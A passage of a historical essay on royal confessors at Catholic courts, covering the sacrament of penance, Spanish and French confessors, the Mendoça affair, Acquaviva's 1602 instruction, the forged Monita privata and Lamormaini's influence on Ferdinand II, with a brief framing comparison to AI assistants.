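# Royal confessors and spiritual advisers: trust, need and influence from the Jesuits to AI assistants

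## What a royal confessor did and how his influence can be judged

A royal confessor was the priest who heard a Catholic monarch's sins and could grant or withhold absolution, forgiveness in God's name. European rulers had kept such priests at court since the high Middle Ages, when the Church required every believer to confess privately. Protestant rulers gave them up at the Reformation, but at Catholic courts they became more prominent than ever, as the historian Nicole Reinhardt writes in *Confessors* (2022), and some rivalled the royal favourite, the minister a king trusted most.

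Later monarchs also relied on other kinds of spiritual advisers. Madame de Maintenon, the devout second wife of Louis XIV of France, had spiritual directors who guided her religious life for many years. Nicholas II and Alexandra of Russia turned to Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with a reputation for healing. Many people now take personal troubles to AI assistants, conversational systems that answer, advise or act for a user, and this has revived some of the old worries about trust and influence.

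In a memorandum of 1608 to Philip III of Spain, Juan de Ribera, the archbishop of Valencia, complained that friars who became royal confessors were soon busy with accounts and affairs of state, at which they were beginners. He wrote that it was a long way from counting coins to counting millions, and from governing a convent to governing the world. López Arandia (2010) quotes the passage at length in *El confesionario regio en la Monarquía Hispánica del siglo XVII*, a study of the Spanish confessors. The sacrament of confession partly explains how men with no skill in government could influence a ruler's decisions.

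### Confession, step by step

The Council of Trent, the assembly of bishops that restated Catholic doctrine against the Protestants, defined the sacrament of penance in November 1551. The doctrine applied to kings and commoners alike. The Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Council of Trent* includes an English text of the decree.

Confession began before the penitent met the priest. The penitent examined his conscience and tried to recall every mortal sin, meaning one grave enough to cut him off from God's grace. He could leave out lesser sins, called venial. Priests influenced even this private stage, because theologians wrote the lists of questions people used to learn what to look for.

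Then the penitent told his sins one by one, with any circumstances that changed their nature. A general admission of sinfulness was not enough, because the bishops at Trent regarded the priest as a judge, who could not pass sentence without knowing the case. A royal confessor therefore had private time with the king, at courts where etiquette kept most people at a distance, and heard about the king's motives and doubts from the king himself.

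The priest then judged how serious each sin was and whether the penitent was truly sorry. The Council of Trent defined contrition as sorrow for the sin together with a purpose of not sinning again. The second part mattered a great deal for a ruler, because his sin could be a continuing policy rather than a single act such as losing his temper. If his confessor judged a tax sinful, the king could not sincerely resolve to stop sinning while he went on collecting it, so repentance required him to change the policy.

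The priest then imposed a penance to fit the offence. The bishops warned that a confessor who gave very light penances for very grave crimes shared in the guilt. Some penances directly affected government. Martín Pérez, a fourteenth-century Castilian whose handbook contained most of the ideas that later writers repeated, wrote that a confessor should make a lord who had imposed an unjust toll repay the travellers. If nobody could find them, the lord should build a hospital or a bridge, ransom captives or support the poor. In either case, he should restore the toll's old terms. Arquero (2022), in *Reyes, señores, súbditos y vasallos*, prints this and many similar instructions from Castilian manuals.

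Absolution came last. The Council of Trent taught that it reconciled the sinner with God, and that the sacrament of penance was necessary for the salvation of anyone who had fallen into grave sin after baptism. The council added that devout people sometimes felt "peace and serenity of conscience" afterwards. But a priest could refuse absolution. In a 1594 work that Arquero quotes, the moralist Alonso de Vega told confessors that in bad cases they might delay or deny it to lords who seized common land or treated their vassals like slaves.

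This gave the confessor leverage, the power to influence someone's decisions that comes from holding something the person needs. Its strength depended on how much the king believed and how much he feared, and it had limits. Dewald (2017), in a review of Reinhardt's work, notes that kings, unlike other Catholics, chose the priests who judged them and could to some extent limit the questions. A king could replace a priest who displeased him. Under Trent's rules, any priest could absolve any sin at the point of death. But the bishops also taught that absolution did nothing if the penitent lacked contrition or the priest was not acting in earnest, so a king who believed them gained little by choosing a lenient confessor.

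### The sins of a king

Confession touched policy mainly because Catholic theologians held that a king could sin as a ruler as well as a private man. Jean Suffren, confessor to Louis XIII of France, argued that a prince needs absolution for both kinds of sin. He considered himself confessor to Louis XIII the king and not merely to Louis de Bourbon the man. Suffren was a Jesuit, a member of the religious order founded in 1540 that supplied confessors to many Catholic courts.

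On this view, a war, a tax or an appointment could become a case of conscience, a practical question in which a ruler asked a theologian to judge whether an act was sinful. The standard guide was a manual for confessors by Martín de Azpilcueta (1492–1586), a leading canon lawyer of the age. It came out in Portuguese in 1552 and, according to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *Martín de Azpilcueta's Manual for Confessors*, was quickly translated into Spanish and other languages.

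Some of Azpilcueta's questions for kings, which Arquero quotes from the 1554 edition, concern money and administration. They ask whether the king had been so careless about building up gold and silver that war or plague would force him to borrow at heavy interest, at the expense of his poor subjects. They also ask whether he had spent more than his revenues on gifts and unnecessary things, piled up treasure out of greed with no public need in view, let the roads become unsafe, or left people in extreme need without help from public funds. Azpilcueta thought that a king who neglected to keep his own grain and livestock might be committing a mortal sin, though he excused one who rented out the land because that brought in more than farming it. He allowed kings to sell offices at an honest price to people they had examined and found worthy, but considered it a sin to sell them to the unworthy.

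Arquero observes that Azpilcueta says more about the misuse of money already raised than about unjust taxes. A confessor who worked through the list conscientiously needed an opinion on the royal budget, because the king had to confess mortal sins and the priest had to judge them.

Pérez held that a lord who knowingly appointed bad officials, out of greed or family feeling, was answerable for all the harm they did. A lord who had made honest enquiries and been deceived was innocent until he learned of the abuses, but became answerable from then on if he let them continue. A confessor who told the king that a judge was corrupt therefore changed the king's moral position.

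Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a Jesuit theologian, wrote the most influential account of the confessor's own duties in *De Officio Principis Christiani Libri Tres* (1619), a book on the duties of a Christian prince dedicated to Władysław, son of the king of Poland. Sandberg, in another review of Reinhardt, explains that Bellarmine's confessor is both judge and doctor and must never behave like a courtier. The confessor attends to both private and public sins, but Forrestal (2018), a third reviewer, stresses that Bellarmine thought he should focus on the public ones.

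Forrestal reports that Catholic moralists rejected wars fought on religious grounds, but their list of just causes had grown longer by the seventeenth century. By then, governments were fighting more wars, and theologians had taken up probabilism, the doctrine that a person may act on a respectable opinion even when the opposite opinion looks stronger. A confessor who reasoned this way could more easily approve what his king wanted, and one who could usually find grounds to approve had less leverage than the doctrine of royal sins would suggest.

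### Spain and France

*Voices of Conscience* (Reinhardt, 2016) is the main modern study of how royal confessors worked at court. It covers about forty men in Spain and France over about 150 years from 1600. Theologians in the two kingdoms shared a doctrine, but the confessor's job was quite different in each.

In Spain the confessor, normally a Dominican friar, had a seat on the council of state. He also sat on many of the juntas, panels of experts that the king convened on particular questions, and Dewald notes that even monetary policy was considered a fit subject for him. López Arandia searched the rules of court etiquette and the royal chapel and found no statement of the confessor's duties. In practice, his most important duty was advising the king on vacant bishoprics and benefices, church posts that carried an income. The councils discussed candidates, but the confessor advised the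 king directly on whom to choose, which gave ambitious clerics throughout the monarchy a reason to please him. Ribera thought that confessors also wanted bishoprics for themselves.

A confessor could also keep other people's proposals from reaching the king. Ribera proposed that a small council of conscience take over much of the confessor's public work, and said he had put the plan to three earlier confessors. None of them had chosen to pass it on to the king.

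The French confessor had no comparable place. French kings took advice from a shifting group of people they chose, and kept poor records of it. They also claimed a near-priestly standing, because bishops anointed them with holy oil at their coronations and their touch supposedly cured scrofula, a disease of the lymph glands. Dewald explains that, as God's anointed, they could tell their confessors to deal with personal sins and leave matters of state alone. A few confessors tried to intervene in matters of state and were quickly silenced. Suffren's claim to absolve the king as king was largely theoretical in France, and over the seventeenth century confessors in both countries increasingly confined themselves to the king's private sins.

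Confessors' apparently greater power in Spain may have come as much from their seat on the council as from the sacrament of confession. When Philip III followed the advice of Luis de Aliaga, his confessor from 1608, he was listening to a priest who could refuse him absolution and who also held a formal place in government. The other councillors could argue with Aliaga as a fellow official, and Forrestal notes that councillors openly challenged confessors in council.

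### Two kinds of trust

A ruler gives emotional trust to an adviser whom he loves or who meets a personal need, whatever the quality of the advice. He gives competence trust to an adviser who has shown skill or knowledge in the matter. The two could be very hard to separate when the adviser was a royal confessor, because many confessors were experts. They had studied moral theology for years and knew how to argue about questions such as whether a tax was sinful.

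They disagreed about how far this expertise extended. In Reinhardt's account, moral theology "aspired to be a meta-discipline", a science above the technical ones that entitled its masters to judge every kind of human action. Aliaga, the new confessor, took this view in his answer to Ribera's memorandum. He wrote that the tribunal of conscience was as far above the king's other tribunals as the soul is above worldly business. Ribera's proposed council would have consisted of the confessor and two theologians from the universities of Salamanca, Valladolid or Alcalá, and would have left the confessor, on his own, responsible only for the care of the king's soul. Aliaga objected that more advisers meant less secrecy and more quarrels. He argued that the king needed only one well-chosen priest, learned, truthful and disinterested, whom he should replace "even tomorrow" if the priest proved unsatisfactory.

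Aliaga was defending his own job, and he did not properly address Ribera's point about coins and millions. A theologian can know that a king sins by ruining his subjects with debt without knowing whether a particular loan will ruin them. If the king accepts the priest's view of the loan because he trusts him with his soul, he is substituting emotional trust for competence trust that the priest has not earned.

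Theological expertise could also lose standing while a king's personal bond with his confessor held. In the 1620s, during France's struggle with Spain over the Valtelline, an Alpine valley on a military route, French pamphleteers ridiculed theological talk of just war as a cover for Spanish dominance. Although kings continued to confess, such attacks badly damaged moral theology as a guide to policy, as Reinhardt (2014) describes in *Just war, royal conscience and the crisis of theological counsel*.

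### The influence test

Access, leverage and trust make influence possible. Whether an adviser influenced a particular decision depends on whether the adviser asked for it, whether the ruler made it, and whether the ruler would have made it anyway.

A confessor influenced a decision to the extent that the king would have decided differently without him. In an invented case, a king plans a salt tax to pay for a war. His finance minister reports riots in two provinces, and the king tells an ambassador that the tax will not survive the winter. A week later he reads his confessor's written opinion that the tax is sinful, and a month after that he withdraws it. Courtiers conclude that the friar is running the treasury, but the king would have withdrawn the tax anyway, so the confessor had almost no influence on the decision.

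In a different ending, the king keeps the tax but limits it to three years and exempts the poorest parishes, terms that only the confessor had proposed. The confessor has then influenced the terms of the tax, but not the king's decision to keep it.

Many accounts of court influence address only the first two questions. The third is harder because no document contains a direct answer. A historian has to look at what the ruler wanted before the advice arrived, who else was pressing for the same thing, and what happened when the adviser asked for something unwelcome. Antonio Sotomayor, confessor to Philip IV of Spain, is an example of an adviser who did so. He helped a junta draw up proposals against what its members saw as papal abuses in the Spanish church. According to Forrestal, Philip lost his nerve at the last minute, and Sotomayor could not persuade him to go ahead.

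The test can mislead in both directions. A king who picks his own confessor may pick one who already agrees with him, so years of harmony between them don't show that the confessor had influence. A king may also quietly drop a plan because he knows what his confessor would say about it, and that influence leaves neither a request nor an act as evidence. On the first problem, Robert Bireley's *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War* (2003) compares Jesuit confessors at four courts, and suggests that a priest who wanted to shape policy could do so only if his prince allowed it. The priest's influence could still be real, but the ruler's own wishes played a part much earlier than hostile courtiers tended to suppose.

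### What the sources can show

Historians will never have the best evidence of a confessor's influence, which is a record of what he and the king said in confession. A priest may never reveal what he hears there, according to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary of the seal of confession. Kings were free to reveal it but seldom wrote it down. So nobody can check whether a confessor threatened to refuse absolution over a war or a tax, or only let people think he had. Historians rely instead on letters, memoranda, council papers, and the reports of diplomats and enemies.

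Memoranda are the most useful of these for the influence test. A volume in Spain's national library preserves Aliaga's written opinions from February to December 1610, many of them on bishoprics and benefices. Aliaga gave his opinion after a council had considered the candidates and before the king decided, so a historian can in principle compare the council's preference, the confessor's advice and the king's choice. Reinhardt says of Aliaga's opinions that "we almost hear the confessor speaking in his own voice". López Arandia is more cautious about the 1610 papers, which cover one confessor in one year, before the height of his power.

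Letters survive very unevenly. Bireley worked mainly from the correspondence between Jesuit confessors and their superior general, the elected head of the order in Rome. Between 1624 and 1635 the superior general sent just under 1,000 letters, more than eighty a year, to William Lamormaini, the emperor's confessor in Vienna. Jean Arnoux, confessor to Louis XIII, received 77 in four years, about nineteen a year. A historian will naturally find more to say about Vienna. The Jesuits had also drawn up rules in 1602 requiring confessors to keep out of politics, so a Jesuit writing to Rome had a reason to play down anything political he had done.

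Diplomats, by contrast, were tempted to exaggerate a confessor's influence. In September 1613 the papal ambassador in Madrid reported that there was hardly a weightier minister in all Christendom than Aliaga, the Spanish king's confessor. The ambassador was in a position to know who was handling church business, but he was also explaining to Rome why Aliaga deserved special treatment. His remark is therefore better evidence of Aliaga's reputation than of any particular decision. That reputation still mattered, because people bring petitions to a man they believe to be powerful.

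No French records comparable to the Spanish council papers survive. Reinhardt takes this as a sign that the French government seldom asked its confessors for opinions, and so had few to file. Many French pamphlets on the failings of royal confessors do survive, many of them by people who thought the confessors too lax or wanted them gone. As a result, the French confessors are best known through their critics.

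## The Jesuits accept the post and write rules for it, 1553–1612

John III of Portugal was the first king to ask for a Jesuit confessor. He wanted Diego Miró and Luis Gonçalves da Câmara to hear his confessions and his family's, but both refused. Ignatius of Loyola, the order's founder and first superior general, overruled them from Rome on 1 February 1553. In *Ignatius on Confessors (1553)*, he praised their humility and then ordered one of them to take the post.

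Miró and Gonçalves objected to the honour of the post. They considered the king's conscience holy and had no worries about it, but Jesuits were supposed to avoid personal ambition, and the two men thought they should refuse a royal confessor's place as firmly as a bishopric or a cardinal's hat. Gonçalves had even stopped hearing the prince's confessions. The refusal came at an awkward time, because Ignatius had recently removed Simão Rodrigues, a close friend of the king, as head of the Jesuits in Portugal.

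### Ignatius's arguments

Ignatius began with the Jesuits' purpose. Their priests gave the sacraments to people of every condition, so they owed a king the same help they owed a pauper. He added that the Jesuits owed more to the Portuguese royal family than to any other Christian rulers. These reasons explain why a Jesuit should not turn a king away, but not why a king's soul deserved special effort. To justify that effort, Ignatius wrote that all the members of a body share in the good of the head, and all subjects share in the good of their sovereign, so spiritual help given to a sovereign should rank above the same help given to anyone else.

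The argument applies equally to harm. Bad advice about debt that might ruin a baker's household might ruin a province if a confessor gave it to a king. By Ignatius's own reasoning, the post called for unusual caution as well as unusual effort. But the danger he discussed was to the priest. He replied that men who only wanted to be safe had no business in an order that worked among people, and that Christ would protect confessors who acted with "a pure and upright intention". Good intentions might keep a confessor from using the king to get a bishopric, but an honest confessor could still be wrong about a loan or a war.

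Ignatius gave one example of the good a confessor could do. John had still not settled the matter of a Catholic patriarch for Ethiopia, and a reminder from his confessor would have helped. Ignatius believed the salvation of whole cities and provinces depended on the matter. This is a modest claim by the influence test, since the king was already dealing with the matter and a confessor could only have hurried him. But the question was diplomatic as well as religious. Ignatius told Miró to keep raising it with the king whether or not he became confessor, and to report to Rome on what he had done. Fifty years later, a Jesuit who did this at court would have come close to breaking the order's rules.

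Ignatius was not much worried that people might accuse Jesuits of chasing honours. He expected them to drop the charge once they saw how humbly the confessors lived. The modern editors of the letter think he may have been too hopeful. The complaint that Jesuit confessors used their access to wield secret power became one of the longest-lasting the order faced.

### Second thoughts

Later Jesuits were less confident. Stone's *Jesuits At Court* traces their attempts to regulate the post through the order's correspondence with the German courts. In 1565 the second general congregation, the order's lawmaking assembly, considered a cardinal's request for a resident theologian. The delegates decided that no Jesuit should live permanently at any prince's court or travel with it, and limited such appointments to a month or two. About ten years later the Jesuits of northern Germany proposed making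 appointments as rare as possible, because experience had shown that living at court harmed the confessor more than his ministry helped the penitent.

A Portuguese Jesuit known as Father Antonio, who preached at the imperial court in Vienna, said much the same in 1576. He told the superior general that every bishop and ambassador wanted several Jesuits around him, and that some of these Jesuits grew used to an independence that hardly suited their rule. He begged to leave, but the superior general kept him there. Stone suggests this may have been because a man so alert to the dangers of court was the least likely to give in to them.

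Princes were also reluctant to let their confessors go. When the order told Father Blyssem to leave Graz in 1578, his penitent, Archduke Charles of Austria, wrote that his removal must not be considered. The papal legate added that even a week without Blyssem would seriously harm the Church in Austria. Claudio Acquaviva, who became superior general in 1581, gave way and made Blyssem head of the Austrian province so he could stay near the archduke. In that post, Blyssem met the same resistance in 1582, when he tried to move a court preacher whose sermons were too long and too violent. The archduchess pleaded with her husband in tears until he had the transfer postponed.

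The fifth general congregation, which met in 1593 and 1594, forbade Jesuits to meddle in public affairs or reason of state and warned them against seeking familiarity with princes. According to Stone, the ban was so sweeping that timid confessors stopped giving advice even on questions that barely touched politics. Acquaviva needed a more exact rule, and a quarrel in Naples gave him another reason to write one.

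### The Mendoça affair

Hernando de Mendoça was a clever Spanish Jesuit with a record of annoying his superiors. In 1597 Acquaviva sent him to Monforte in Galicia to keep him away from bad company. There he befriended the count and countess of Lemos, the protectors of the local Jesuit college, who took him hunting and chose him as their confessor. The countess, Catalina de Sandoval, was the sister of the duke of Lerma, the favourite of Philip III of Spain. When her husband became viceroy of Naples in 1599, all three sailed for Italy without waiting for permission from Mendoça's superior.

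Reinhardt (2017), in *Hernando de Mendoça (1562–1617), General Acquaviva, and the Controversy over Confession*, reconstructs what happened next from the Jesuit archives. Acquaviva at first granted the countess almost every privilege and exemption she requested for her confessor. He had good reason to seek her favour. Lerma had great power at the Spanish court, and the order badly needed allies because the pope seemed likely to condemn a Jesuit doctrine on grace and free will. But by granting the exemptions, Acquaviva taught both the countess and Mendoça that the rules were negotiable.

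The viceroy died in October 1601. Three days later the head of the Jesuit house in Naples wrote to Rome that Mendoça had used his position to enrich himself, and that there were secret plans to make him a bishop. Others complained of his silk slippers, his elegant clothes and his nights out. Acquaviva suspected malicious gossip and ordered the priests who had spread it to retract. In January 1602, however, he sent an investigator, Francesco Vipera. His instructions to Vipera show that he did not think Mendoça had taken kickbacks, but accepted that Mendoça had behaved foolishly and like a courtier.

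Vipera was a poor choice, since he had already quarrelled with Mendoça for staying in the Lemos palace at Genoa instead of the Jesuit house. The countess refused to receive him and threatened to withdraw her protection from the order unless Acquaviva banished the priests who had accused her confessor. On 26 January Acquaviva wrote to Mendoça that a confessor owed obedience first to God and the superior general, not to his penitent. A good confessor, he wrote, would have corrected the countess and taught her to direct her affection to the Society as a whole.

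Mendoça and the countess bypassed Acquaviva and appealed to Pope Clement VIII, who issued a document clearing Mendoça's name and forbidding any investigation of his conduct. When the countess returned to Spain, the pope also allowed Mendoça to serve as her confessor without supervision from his superiors.

Mendoça used his penitent's trust to escape his order's control, whereas enemies of the Jesuits feared that a confessor would use a ruler's trust to serve the order. Her attachment to him gave him a protector, and he began to serve her rather than Acquaviva. Nothing in the story suggests that he had to threaten to refuse her absolution. She defended him because she was fond of him and took the attacks as an insult to herself. This is a clear case of emotional trust, though she may have led the campaign as much as he did.

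Jesuit historians have generally treated the affair as one man's disobedience. Reinhardt thinks it may also have been a fight over corruption. In 1602 Mendoça published three short treatises on the principles he had followed in advising the viceroy. In them he attacked favouritism and the sale of offices. He argued that kings and viceroys did not fully own the posts they gave out, and that subjects had a right to competent officials, which a ruler denied them when he sold a post to whoever could pay. A viceroy had even less freedom than a king, because royal laws limited what he could sell. Mendoça also blamed the Neapolitan clergy for letting their penitents continue to trade in offices.

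Advice like this would have made him enemies among people who bought and sold offices, and they had little to fear from him once the viceroy was dead. Three churchmen known for strictness endorsed the treatises, including two Jesuits whom Acquaviva trusted as informants. But the treatises appeared only after the accusations, and Reinhardt allows that Mendoça may have published them to discredit his critics. Mendoça's introduction mentions going into further detail in confession, which suggests that he began writing while the viceroy was alive.

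The two readings can both be true, since Mendoça could wear silk slippers and still be right about corrupt judges. We cannot know how far the viceroy listened to him. The treatises show what Mendoça wanted a ruler to do, and the surviving complaints come mostly from people who disliked him. The pope had Acquaviva hand over Mendoça's letters, which have since disappeared. Acquaviva also preferred to hear the most sensitive reports in person, so they left no written record.

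Back in Spain, Mendoça joined the Jesuits who were campaigning against Acquaviva's "tyranny" and wrote a memorandum on the order's own use of confession. Ordinary Jesuits did not normally confess to their superior, but only he could absolve certain sins, and the congregation of 1593–94 had added sedition and disobedience to these. A Jesuit who had criticised his superior might therefore have to confess it to him. The superior could not lawfully use what he heard, but Mendoça doubted that he would forget it when governing.

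The campaign lost its protectors after Clement died in 1605 and the countess fell out with her brother. In 1607 Philip III nominated Mendoça as bishop of Cuzco in Peru, and Acquaviva agreed to release him from the order. Mendoça died there with a good reputation as a bishop.

### Acquaviva's instruction

Acquaviva signed his instruction for the confessors of princes on 10 February 1602, fifteen days after his rebuke to Mendoça. Papers from the Naples inquiry lie among the drafts of the instruction in the Roman archive. Reinhardt suggests that the affair may have been decisive, and several passages read like a reply to it. Still, the troubles at Graz had given Acquaviva similar reasons to write an instruction twenty years earlier. The sixth general congregation ratified the instruction in 1608, and it became part of the order's permanent law.

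Acquaviva's instruction begins by saying that the Society should supply a court confessor only when it could not avoid the request, and should choose him with great care. Stone explains that the order had often suffered in one country because a Jesuit had given offence in another. No one could become a permanent court confessor without the consent of his provincial, the head of his Jesuit province. Before consenting, the provincial had to give the prince a copy of the instruction and tell him, politely but firmly, that the confessor still owed full obedience to his superiors. Acquaviva was trying to prevent a repeat of the case of Archduke Charles, who had regarded his confessor as his own property.

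The rules on daily life were just as strict. The confessor had to live in a Jesuit college under the same discipline as everybody else. When he travelled with the court, he had to sleep in a Jesuit house or, if there was none, ask another religious community for a bed rather than stay with the prince. The 1602 draft allowed no exceptions "no matter under what pretext", even when the prince's business required secrecy, and required the provincial to step in where he found abuse. These rules addressed the independence that Father Antonio had described and Mendoça had enjoyed in the viceroy's palace. They were easy to check because anyone could see whether the confessor had returned for the night.

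Under the draft, a confessor could not hold money or give or receive presents. Even small gifts had caused trouble. In 1585 Blyssem had to assure Acquaviva that a Father Saxo, a favourite at Graz, had cheerfully given up an expensive little alarm clock from a nobleman so that the order could sell it to benefit its novices. The congregation of 1608 made the rule harder to evade by declaring that Jesuits who dealt with princes could accept nothing for their own use and that superiors could not grant exceptions. This was sensible, because Acquaviva's own leniency had helped create the Mendoça problem.

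Politics was the hardest subject. The confessor had to stay out of secular business, and *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War* quotes the instruction to "avoid even the appearance of exercising political power". He could not carry messages between the prince and his ministers, because every petitioner would then have needed to please him. Acquaviva humbly asked the king to enforce the ban. This was odd, because a king who wanted his confessor's opinion on a treaty was the person most likely to break the ban.

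But another clause required the prince to hear his confessor on more than the sins he had confessed, including injustice, oppression and other scandals that officials had caused without the prince's knowledge. Most government business can be described as just or unjust. A confessor who tells a viceroy that he sins by selling judgeships is preventing injustice, but he is also advising on appointments, which is plainly political. Acquaviva gave no test for distinguishing moral counsel from political advice, and his successors did not find one either.

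The rules required the confessor to work always to turn the prince's devotion away from himself and towards the Society, because personal devotion was "a pestilence for him and the order". Acquaviva had told Mendoça almost the same thing. A prince attached to the Jesuits as a whole could accept a new confessor when the old one left, and a confessor without a personal following would find it harder to defy Rome.

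This solved the order's problem more than the prince's. It did not tell the confessor to make the prince less dependent or encourage him to judge advice on its merits. The prince would still trust for emotional reasons, but his trust would benefit the order. An outsider could fairly say that it gave the Jesuits, as a body, the hold over rulers that their enemies accused them of wanting.

Nobody could check whether a confessor followed the rules where it mattered most, in his advice to the king. A provincial could find out where he slept and whether he owned a clock, but the seal of confession protected whatever he told the king about a war. The provincial could recall him, but risked offending a patron on whom the order's colleges depended. The pope could overrule everyone, as Clement had done in Naples. The wars that began in 1618 would put these arrangements under far greater strain.

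### The forged instructions

In 1612, ten years after Acquaviva signed his instruction, someone printed what amounted to a parody of it. The *Monita privata Societatis Iesu* (Private Instructions of the Society of Jesus) purported to be a confidential manual for Jesuit superiors. Its sixteen short chapters, in formal Latin, imitate the order's official style well. *Monita privata (secreta) Societatis Iesu* (Maryks, Awianowicz and Grześkowiak, 2025) contains the text and a translation.

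The chapter on winning princes recommends flattery. When a ruler wants to marry a relative or start an unpopular war, Jesuits should encourage him and supply reasons. They should give small presents to his inner circle to learn what he likes, propose brides from families friendly to the order, and place devoted maids with the women, who will report their mistresses' secrets. In confession they should follow lenient authors so that great men come to rely on Jesuit confessors.

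A later chapter explains how a confessor can control appointments without seeming to. He first impresses on the ruler that God is gravely offended when offices go to the wrong people. He insists that he does not want to interfere in government and speaks only out of duty. Next he describes the virtues that a good official needs. Mutual friends then propose candidates who are friends of the Society, and the confessor, who has kept a list of their names, praises them. He should also arrange to hear quickly when an official dies.

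The forger chose this material cleverly, because the first steps were respectable. Mendoça had argued in print that a ruler sins by giving offices to the unworthy, and Acquaviva's instruction let confessors speak to princes about injustice. The forger kept the doctrine but added a greedy motive. Other passages reverse the real rules in the same way. Acquaviva banned gifts, but the forger had Jesuits give them to courtiers. The forger wrote about 500 words on keeping rich widows unmarried and managing their incomes, and 65 on contempt for riches.

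According to the closing paragraph, if the instructions leak, superiors should deny them and produce the order's general rules, which forbid everything in them. Acquaviva's instruction was the best evidence that the book was a forgery, but a Jesuit who cited it was doing what the book prescribed, so a suspicious reader would take it as evidence that the book was genuine.

There are better grounds for calling it false. The first edition came with hostile testimonies about the Jesuits and a mocking poem, and one of the testimonies twisted Acquaviva's surname, "living water", into "Bloody-Water". An enemy could have added these to a genuine manual, but Acquaviva's private letters are stronger evidence. If his public rules had been a cover, his confidential letters should have contradicted them. Instead, in January 1602 he was privately scolding Mendoça for the very behaviour that the public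 rules condemned, and losing the argument. The wider correspondence shows superiors general struggling to move or restrain individual confessors, with no sign of a master plan.

The book's authorship is less certain. Tradition blames Hieronim Zahorowski, a Polish Jesuit who supposedly published it in Kraków in 1614 to avenge his dismissal in 1613. Reinhardt also dates it to 1614 and attributes it to a disgruntled Jesuit. But Maryks and colleagues studied the type in surviving copies and concluded that a press in Nysa, in Silesia, probably printed it in 1612. If they are right, the book appeared before Zahorowski's dismissal and cannot have been his revenge for it. They suspect that people in Venice, which had expelled the Jesuits in 1606, produced it with former members of the order. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is mostly the hostile testimonies and letters printed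 with the text.

Readers believed the book partly because so much of its background was true. It opens by paraphrasing a real Jesuit rule and calls members "ours", as Jesuits did. Jesuits did confess princes, court rich patrons and teach a flexible moral theology. In 1541 Ignatius had advised two companions to study the temperament of influential people and adapt to it, though he meant them to win souls that way. Current events also made the book more believable. Polish nobles had rebelled in 1606, partly over what they saw as Jesuit interference, and in 1612 the young Louis XIII of France became engaged to a Habsburg princess, a match many people credited to Jesuits.

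Three rebuttals appeared within six years. The Polish Jesuit Mateusz Bembus published one in 1615, and a lay nobleman, Jan Ostroróg, defended the order in a letter to his sons, printed in 1616. The German Jesuit Jacob Gretser answered the book at length in 1618. The rebuttals did little to slow the book's spread. Printers brought out more than two hundred editions over the centuries, and from 1654 some editions replaced "private" in the title with the more sinister "secret".

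Mendoça's memorandum against his own order leaked in a French translation in 1615, and polemicists began to use it alongside the forgery. Half a century later, opponents of Eberhard Nithard, the Jesuit confessor of Queen Mariana of Spain, drew on both to argue that she should not trust him with state business, because he might pass it on to Rome.

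## Confessors in Vienna and Paris, 1602–1643

During the Thirty Years War, Jesuits heard the confessions of both the Holy Roman Emperor in Vienna and the king of France in Paris. They all served under Acquaviva's instruction of 1602, but the confessors in Vienna had far more power over policy, at least until 1635. The war grew out of a rebellion that began in May 1618, when a group of Bohemian Protestants threw two Catholic regents and a secretary out of a window of Prague castle. It spread through the Holy Roman Empire, a union of about 1,000 mostly German territories under an elected emperor, where Catholics and Protestants had long quarrelled over church property. In 1635 Catholic France openly joined the Protestant side. Its chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, believed that the Habsburg rulers of Austria and Spain were using religion to cover their ambitions.

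### An exception for religion

Muzio Vitelleschi succeeded Acquaviva as superior general in 1615 and held the post for thirty years. The congregation that elected him tried to define which politics Jesuits had to avoid. It gave treaties, disputed successions and wars as examples, and barred Jesuits from "public consultations or negotiations" about them. Bireley (2002), in *The Jesuits and Politics in Time of War*, points out that this wording appeared to leave a confessor free to give the same advice in private.

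Vitelleschi allowed Jesuits more involvement in politics. In June 1621 he wrote to Jerónimo de Florencia, a preacher at the Spanish court, about protecting Catholic worship in the Valtelline. He agreed that affairs of state were normally foreign to a Jesuit's vocation, but wrote that a Jesuit who could intervene in politics had a duty to do so when the faith was at stake. In 1642 he even allowed another confessor to attend his prince's council, provided the confessor kept silent and did not vote.

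Vitelleschi did firmly oppose Jesuits holding government office. He spent years trying to end the official career of Hernando de Salazar, confessor to the count-duke of Olivares, Spain's chief minister. Salazar was a finance specialist, and people credited him with the idea for a hated stamp tax. A ban on office, like Acquaviva's rules on lodging and presents, was easy to check. The exception for religion was much harder to limit, because in a war partly about church land, a confessor could present almost any decision as a defence of the faith.

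### Lamormaini and Ferdinand II

William Lamormaini, a Luxemburger born in 1570, was rector of the Jesuit university at Graz from 1613 to 1621. The future emperor Ferdinand II governed Inner Austria from the same city until 1619, and the two became close friends. Lamormaini followed him to Vienna and became his confessor in 1624, when the previous one, Martin Becan, died. Years later, when half the court was attacking Lamormaini, Ferdinand told him, "So long, my Father, have we been companions through life," and added that nobody would separate them. The fellow Jesuit who recorded these words in a manuscript biography admitted they were approximate, but Ferdinand's behaviour matched them.

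This was unusually durable emotional trust. Lamormaini had also earned some competence trust by running a university. But his career had given him little practice in judging how many enemies an army could fight or how much property a Protestant prince would surrender.

On 25 March 1624 Ferdinand vowed in the imperial chapel to do whatever circumstances seemed to permit for the good of religion. Lamormaini reported the vow to Rome, and Vitelleschi replied with "incredible joy of soul". At about the same time, Vitelleschi sent the new confessor a copy of the 1602 instruction, so Lamormaini began the job under rules against involvement in politics just after the emperor had promised God a religious policy.

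Ferdinand's upbringing and education were enough to make him a militant Catholic without a confessor's influence. His parents were devout. When the Jesuit college at Graz became a university in 1586, he was its first student, at the age of eight, and he later studied with the Jesuits at Ingolstadt in Bavaria. He took over the government of Inner Austria in 1596 and carried out a hard campaign to restore Catholicism there. His confessor throughout those years was the Jesuit Bartholomew Viller. *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War* describes a 1621 addition to Ferdinand's will, which set out the principle he had followed, that a ruler's first responsibility was to keep his people in the Catholic faith. In the same document he recommended the Jesuits to his heir as men who were more hated than others and so needed more protection.

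### The Edict of Restitution

Catholic armies won a series of victories between 1620 and 1626, and by early 1628 they controlled much of central and northern Germany. Lamormaini believed God had given the Catholics these victories so that they could restore the Church. Adam Contzen, the Jesuit confessor of Maximilian of Bavaria, agreed. Maximilian was Ferdinand's cousin and most important German ally, so the two confessors had influence with the two strongest Catholic princes in the empire.

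Contzen put the case to Maximilian in September 1627, writing that the moment was especially suitable and would be hard to recover if they let it pass. He mentioned only one objection, that Protestants would hate the plan. He answered that God would easily protect Maximilian from human hatred because the cause was God's, and that the prayers and love of Catholics would make up for it. Contzen did not discuss what the Protestants might do in response, such as seeking military help from a foreign king.

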